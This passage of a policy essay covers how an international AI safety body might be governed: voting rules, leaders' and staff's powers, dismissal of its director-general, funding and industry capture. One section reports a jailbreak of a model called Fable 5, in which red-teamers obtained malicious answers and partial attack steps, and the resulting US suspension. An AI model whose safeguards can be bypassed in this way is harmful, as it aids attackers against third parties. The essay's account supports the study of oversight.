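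This condition would apply directly to companies, unlike the certification of countries that Trager and colleagues proposed, so it could work even if the United States refused to join. A developer that wanted customers in Tokyo, Delhi and Berlin would have to give the testers access. Some developers' employees might welcome it. A participant at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 said that people at several American AI companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

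Another adviser at the same meeting pointed out that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because Canada lacks the chips. Countries without chips still have some power as buyers, but only if they are prepared to go without the product. Companies have already tested this in the EU, where Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants middle powers to secure guaranteed access to frontier models, partly to defend themselves against cyberattacks. But a government that urgently needs a model for defence cannot credibly threaten to keep it out. Leicht has also argued that middle powers should base their AI policy on national interests instead of global governance, and a government that followed this advice might choose a private deal with Washington over a common test.

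A coalition could make its threat more credible by starting with tests that place little burden on developers and delay no releases. If its access condition applied only to models on sale, a company could keep its most capable system for its own researchers and never let the staff see it. The condition would then miss internal agents, the kind of system METR examined in early 2026. The coalition could instead require access to every model above a given capability, including internal ones, before a company may sell any of its AI products in the shared market. This would be harder to negotiate, and the company's home government could still forbid compliance.

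## What leaders keep and how they control the staff

Governments that can forbid a company to admit inspectors will also want to keep some decisions away from the body's staff. They would probably insist on deciding for themselves how much risk to accept, what the body may regulate, how large its budget is, which countries may join, and what happens to anyone who breaks a standard.

Staff can advise on all five decisions, but their expertise does not settle any of them. If staff could widen the mandate, they might extend it from cyberattacks to political persuasion, where member states disagree about what counts as harm. Admitting a country can give it access to sensitive test results, and a budget commits taxpayers' money. Enforcement may have the gravest consequences. In the coalition draft, Scher and colleagues expect countries to begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions against anyone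 building superintelligence, but would let them escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. No government is likely to let an international official make that choice.

### Consent and the technocratic reply

The main argument for reserving these decisions for leaders is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it and be able to remove whoever imposed it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) objects that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries now decides which AI systems to develop and release, and lacks the legitimacy to decide for the rest of the world. It calls for a "legitimate and globally representative process" for risks that all of humanity bears. Replacing the companies' managers with fifty international engineers would not answer this objection, because nobody could vote the engineers out, even if they made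 better decisions.

Governments are an imperfect substitute for the public. Many never face a free election, and even in a democracy a voter can influence the director-general only through a parliament, a cabinet and a delegate. But governments must write the standards into national law and pay for them, so the staff can achieve little without their consent.

Technocrats, who want experts to decide, reply that leaders give too little weight to harm that comes later or happens abroad. Suppose blocking a model's sale costs its home country $2 billion this year and prevents an expected $10 billion of damage worldwide in five years. A patient leader who discounts future losses by 5% a year values the prevented damage at about $7.7 billion and blocks the sale. A leader who expects to be out of office soon and discounts by 30% a year values it at only $1.7 billion and allows the sale. The patient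 leader would also allow it if only a quarter of the damage would occur at home and the leader counted only that quarter, valued at $1.9 billion.

Many governments have accepted this kind of argument about interest rates. In Britain, ministers set the inflation target, but since 1997 a committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate, partly because politicians were tempted to cut rates before elections. The Treasury can give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, but the orders lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. This limit restrains the politicians, unlike the thirty-day limit in the draft AI treaties, which restrains the staff.

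An AI body could copy this division, but its leaders would find it harder to check the staff's work. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, but nobody can observe whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The technocrats' reply is more convincing about when leaders should decide than about whether they should. Leaders have less opportunity to protect their own industry if they set the accepted risk before knowing which company's model will exceed it.

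### The US order of June 2026

Leaders do not always protect their own industry. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

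The executive branch made the decision, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that a finding by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alarmed the Commerce Department. On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's attempts to break safeguards, had written that his team obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, he wrote, the model would sometimes carry out several steps of an attack. It was unclear whether his post had influenced the order.

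Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor software flaws that were already public and that other available models could find without a jailbreak. According to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*, the company later conceded that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model the company tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

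The company and the government settled the matter by negotiation, without an independent review. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for those users while Fable 5 stayed off. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models were back the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards that it says block 99% of such attempts. It also agreed to give the government early access to future models that could affect national security. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US has no set process for approving frontier models.

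The government acted faster than the draft treaties would require any council to act, and against one of its country's most valuable companies. But it named no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, and its order, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off every American customer. A technical staff could have tested within days whether models already on sale found the same flaws. If they did, withdrawing Fable 5 would have reduced the risk very little. A charter could leave emergency withdrawals to leaders but require the staff to publish such a comparison within a week, without details that would help an attacker.

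### Two proposals for dividing the work

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a treaty that separates political decisions from scientific ones. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by their risk to global public safety. Systems in the lowest tier need no common rules, those in the second need a licence, those in the third may run only in a joint international laboratory, and those in the fourth may not be developed until someone makes them safer. A council of governments sets the boundaries between the tiers. A scientific commission estimates the risk of each kind of system, and an agency writes the licensing standards.

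Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) with the narrower purpose of preventing global catastrophes. Governments would have a veto when GAITO defines its basic ethical standards, and independent working groups would develop the technical standards. Large AI companies would be members alongside states, research institutes and civil society groups.

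| Task | Framework Convention | GAITO |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the basic limits | Council of governments | Members, with a veto for governments |
| Writing technical standards | Agency | Independent working groups |
| Acting against violators | Council decides, on the agency's advice | Member states, partly by cutting off access |
| Role of AI companies | Apply for licences | Members |

The council in the Framework Convention would also keep some individual decisions. The joint laboratory could train a system above the licensed maximum only if the agency recommended it and the council authorised it. This seems sensible, because such decisions would be rare and would expose everyone to risk.

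Although the commission would be called advisory, its risk estimates could decide whether an AI system is legal. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a model for the council. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council bans any AI system whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. Nine members of the commission estimate one system's chance at 1 in 50,000, and a tenth estimates it at 1 in 5,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise using the most conservative figure in a reasonable range when scientists disagree, so the system is legal unless the tenth estimate counts as reasonable. Leaders could keep control of this choice by deciding in advance how many experts must share an estimate before it counts.

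Bayer's scheme depends on separating ethical standards from technical ones, which is as hard as separating risk management from risk assessment. She also wants the treaty to avoid human rights and other values on which states disagree. This would make agreement easier, but it would leave governments few ethical standards to veto, and the working groups would make most of the difficult choices.

Bayer would enforce the standards through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs use a model. Providers of the most capable APIs would have to sign a contract with GAITO and could lose their access keys if they broke it. She compares this to ICANN's control over who can use internet domain names, which it coordinates. Cutting off a provider could shut down a business overnight. But Bayer would leave enforcement to member states, so a government could presumably protect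 a company that GAITO wanted to exclude.

### When heads of state take part

The leaders in these proposals would rarely attend in person. Ambassadors and other delegates do most of the voting on the councils of international agencies, usually on instructions from their governments. Even the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has only a "high-level governmental segment" (UN General Assembly, 2025), which ministers can attend as well as presidents.

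National leaders sometimes act in person instead of through delegates. The leaders of the EU's member states meet at least four times a year in the European Council, which sets the EU's direction but does not pass its laws. The UN Security Council occasionally meets at the level of heads of state, as in 2009, when Barack Obama chaired a session on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise that delegates probably could not have made for them.

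Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in September 2026. Afterwards, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such talks could help a future council, though they do not give either government a vote on the other's standards. If a delegate had instructions to veto a new limit, a call between the two presidents might resolve the dispute within a day.

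It would make sense for heads of state to approve the accepted risk when the body is founded and every few years after that. They could also decide on the most serious enforcement measures. A charter that required them to meet more often would probably cause delays, because two presidents can take months to arrange a summit.

### The arithmetic of voting rules

Voting rules strongly affect how often governments can act. If each of n members approves a proposal with probability p, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them approve is

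p^n

When p is 0.9, this is 81% for two members but only 21% for 15. A majority of 15 needs at least eight votes, and the chance of getting them is

Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(15−k) ≈ 0.99997

Here k is the number of members who approve. The proposal would fail about once in 30,000 votes. The table also covers a more controversial subject, where each member approves with a probability of only 0.6.

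| Votes needed | Each approves with probability 0.9 | Each approves with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 members | 81% | 36% |
| All of 15 | 21% | 0.05% |
| Majority of 15, with a veto for 5 of them | 59% | 8% |
| Two-thirds of 15 | 99.8% | 40% |
| Majority of 15 | Almost 100% | 79% |

If a council votes on every update, its members must almost always approve for all the updates to pass. If the staff proposed four changes a year and the United States and China each independently approved a change with probability 0.9, all four would pass in only 43% of years.

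Real governments do not decide independently. Allies vote together, all members read the same staff report, and a powerful state can pressure many others at once, as the United States did before the shipping vote in 2025. Suppose the 15 members form three blocs of five, and each bloc approves as a unit with probability 0.9. The chance of unanimity rises to 73%, while the chance of a majority falls to 97%. The simple calculation therefore understates the chance of unanimity and overstates the chance of a majority.

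Rivalry has the opposite effect and makes unanimity less likely. If the United States and China each approve 60% of proposals but tend to like different ones, as few as 20% of proposals could win approval from both. If they always agreed, that share would be 60%. Each government's approval rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a two-member council would approve proposals.

### Two seats or fifteen

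Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two, the United States and China, because most frontier development takes place there and neither country would accept an agreement that ignored its interests. They also argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes. Two delegates can meet more quickly than 15, but the table shows that two members with vetoes approve fewer changes than 15 members who vote by majority. The argument therefore holds only if the larger council also requires unanimity.

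Other countries could join the council later if the first two agreed. Until then, the council could let some of them join its debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join the coalition anyway and mention economic sanctions for those that need stronger incentives. Countries that joined under threat of sanctions would not have meaningfully consented.

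The If Anyone Builds It draft would give the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats on its 15-member council. States would elect the other ten members to two-year terms, with seats spread across the regions of the world. Scher and colleagues note that the permanent five would join an agreement only if it suited their security and economic interests, which is probably the best argument for guaranteeing them seats.

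The permanent five are a poor choice as a list of the countries that matter most to AI. The victors of the Second World War gave themselves these seats in 1945. Britain, France and Russia would have guaranteed places, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, would have to win an election. The three extra seats also don't make the council much more representative. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, and adding the other three raises the share to about a quarter.

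Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips but is not a UN member, so neither council has an obvious place for it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visit Taiwanese nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan would then accept the standards and inspections without a vote on either.

With one vote each and no vetoes, the permanent five could not decide anything by themselves. Appointing a director-general takes two-thirds of the votes, however, so the five could block a candidate with the help of one ally. The ten elected members could also block a candidate whom the five supported.

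### Choosing the experts

Governments can influence what experts conclude by choosing who they are. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI. He recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

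The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, objected that the UN should concentrate on core missions such as peace and security instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries discuss AI on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. That equal footing may be part of what the United States disliked, since the country benefits from knowing more than other governments.

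Ukraine had a narrower objection. According to the United Nations, its delegate told the Assembly that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. But because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one expert without opposing the other 39. This protects experts from governments that dislike their nationality or views, but it makes a justified objection harder to act on. A charter could let states challenge an individual candidate in writing and require a two-thirds vote to remove that candidate.

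Some governments also tried to influence the panel's work. China's delegate asked it to make capacity building a core issue. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain's request would be worth copying in a charter, because published procedures make it easier to notice when a government has pressured the experts.

### How to dismiss a director-general

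Both draft treaties give the director-general a four-year term that the council can renew once. In the coalition draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to the appointment and the renewal. A director-general who wanted a second term would therefore have a strong reason not to offend either country, particularly in the third and fourth years. A single term of six or seven years would remove this incentive, although a bad appointee would stay in office longer.

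The councils can also recall the director-general early, and neither draft requires them to give a reason. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how one determined government can use such a power. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000, a year before it was due to end, member states renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005.

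In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. He denied this. He has since said that the United States wanted to remove him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have allowed inspections there a year before the American invasion.

The United States first proposed a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. On 21 March, 17 members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 18 abstained, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all council members. It would have passed if only the votes for and against had counted, since 17 of 22 is 77%.

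The United States then called a special session of the conference of all member states, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part voted to remove him. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

He complained to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. In July 2003, the tribunal rejected this and set the dismissal aside. It found the stated reason, a lack of confidence, extremely vague. The judges reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to "pressures and to political change" if states could dismiss the head of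 an organisation at will. They accepted that serious misconduct could justify a dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the person's defence.

The OPCW paid Bustani his salary for the rest of his term, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros for costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a new director-general had replaced him a year earlier, so the United States still got what it wanted. Staff at other organisations could have concluded that offending a major government was still dangerous.

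Lawyers disagree about the judgment. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* presents it as a victory for the autonomy of international organisations. *Casenote*, another commentary, points out that the head of an organisation is more than an employee. A director-general who can impose standards on member states has political power, and governments can reasonably want a way to remove someone who abuses it.

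A recall would be easier to defend in court under the draft AI treaties, which expressly allow it, than under the chemical weapons treaty, which did not mention dismissal. The ISIA draft requires a two-thirds majority but does not specify whether abstentions count. If they do not, and five of ten members at a meeting abstain, four governments could dismiss the director-general. Under the coalition draft, a recall could instead be too difficult, because the United States and China must both agree to it. A director-general who favoured China could stay in office as long as China wanted, although the United States could veto his or her decisions.

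A better rule for dismissing the director-general would require a vote of two-thirds of all members, written reasons, and a hearing before independent judges within about a month. Recent staff decisions should also stay in force after a dismissal until governments vote on them separately. Otherwise, a government that lacked the votes to cancel a new training limit might try to remove the person who imposed it.

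### Who pays

Money can give a government more control than its vote does. Under the ISIA draft, all member states would pay on a scale based on the one for the UN's budget, of which the United States pays 22% and China 20%. A conference in which every state has one vote would adopt the agency's budget on the council's recommendation. Many small contributors could therefore approve spending that a few large ones opposed, and the large ones could respond by not paying.

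In the coalition draft, only council members fund the body, and both must agree on its budget. If the United States and China each paid half, either could stop half of the body's work by withholding its share. Either could also refuse to approve a budget increase, which would have a similar effect over time because the cost of testing frontier models grows quickly.

The UN is slow to penalize states that withhold money. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly only once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. If an AI body used the same rule, the United States could withhold almost two years of payments without losing its vote. To cover the missing payments, the body would need a reserve of 44% of its annual budget if the United States paid the same share as at the UN, or a full year's budget if it paid half. Few governments would be happy to fund a reserve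 meant to help the body resist them, but the staff cannot be very independent without one.

Voluntary contributions create a different kind of dependence because donors often decide how their money is used. The ISIA draft allows such contributions for safety research and for helping countries build expertise and use safe AI. It does not provide for voluntary funding of inspections, which makes it harder for a rich donor to pay for closer inspection of a rival.

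### Capture by the companies

Staff who are independent of governments can still become dependent on the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Bayer argues that the largest technology companies already have so much infrastructure, computing power, data and political influence that they behave somewhat like medieval lords, and that their lobbying amounts to capture.

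An AI body would be particularly vulnerable because most of the people it needs work for AI companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model. The body would have to hire from the companies, and many of its employees would expect to return.

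Some staff would also arrive with shares in AI developers. An engineer with $2 million of stock in a former employer would lose $100,000 if holding back a model cut the share price by 5%. The body could require new staff to sell such shares, wait a year before returning to a developer, and stay out of decisions about former employers. But these rules would make recruitment harder, and if 20 of the body's 40 specialists had worked at the same company, the last rule would exclude half the team whenever the body tested that company's models.

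Government control does not reliably prevent companies from capturing the staff, because companies lobby governments too. A developer that failed to persuade the staff could ask its home government to veto a standard, block a reappointment or cut the budget. Protecting the director-general from dismissal therefore also offers some protection against capture.

Bayer proposes making companies members, so that they lobby openly and share responsibility for the result. She points out that engineers from rival companies often agree on standards when their governments cannot, for example at the IEEE, a professional body that publishes technical standards. But a standard for connecting devices helps every company sell more of them, whereas a safety limit can keep a product off the market. Established developers might also support rules that are expensive for new competitors to follow.

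Companies could contribute their knowledge without having a vote. The staff could invite written evidence from any developer before setting a threshold, publish it with the dangerous details removed, and explain which arguments they accepted. In an emergency, they could take these steps after setting the threshold. Under such a rule, other experts could have compared Amazon's finding about Fable 5 with Anthropic's rebuttal, instead of relying on press reports and Anthropic's account.
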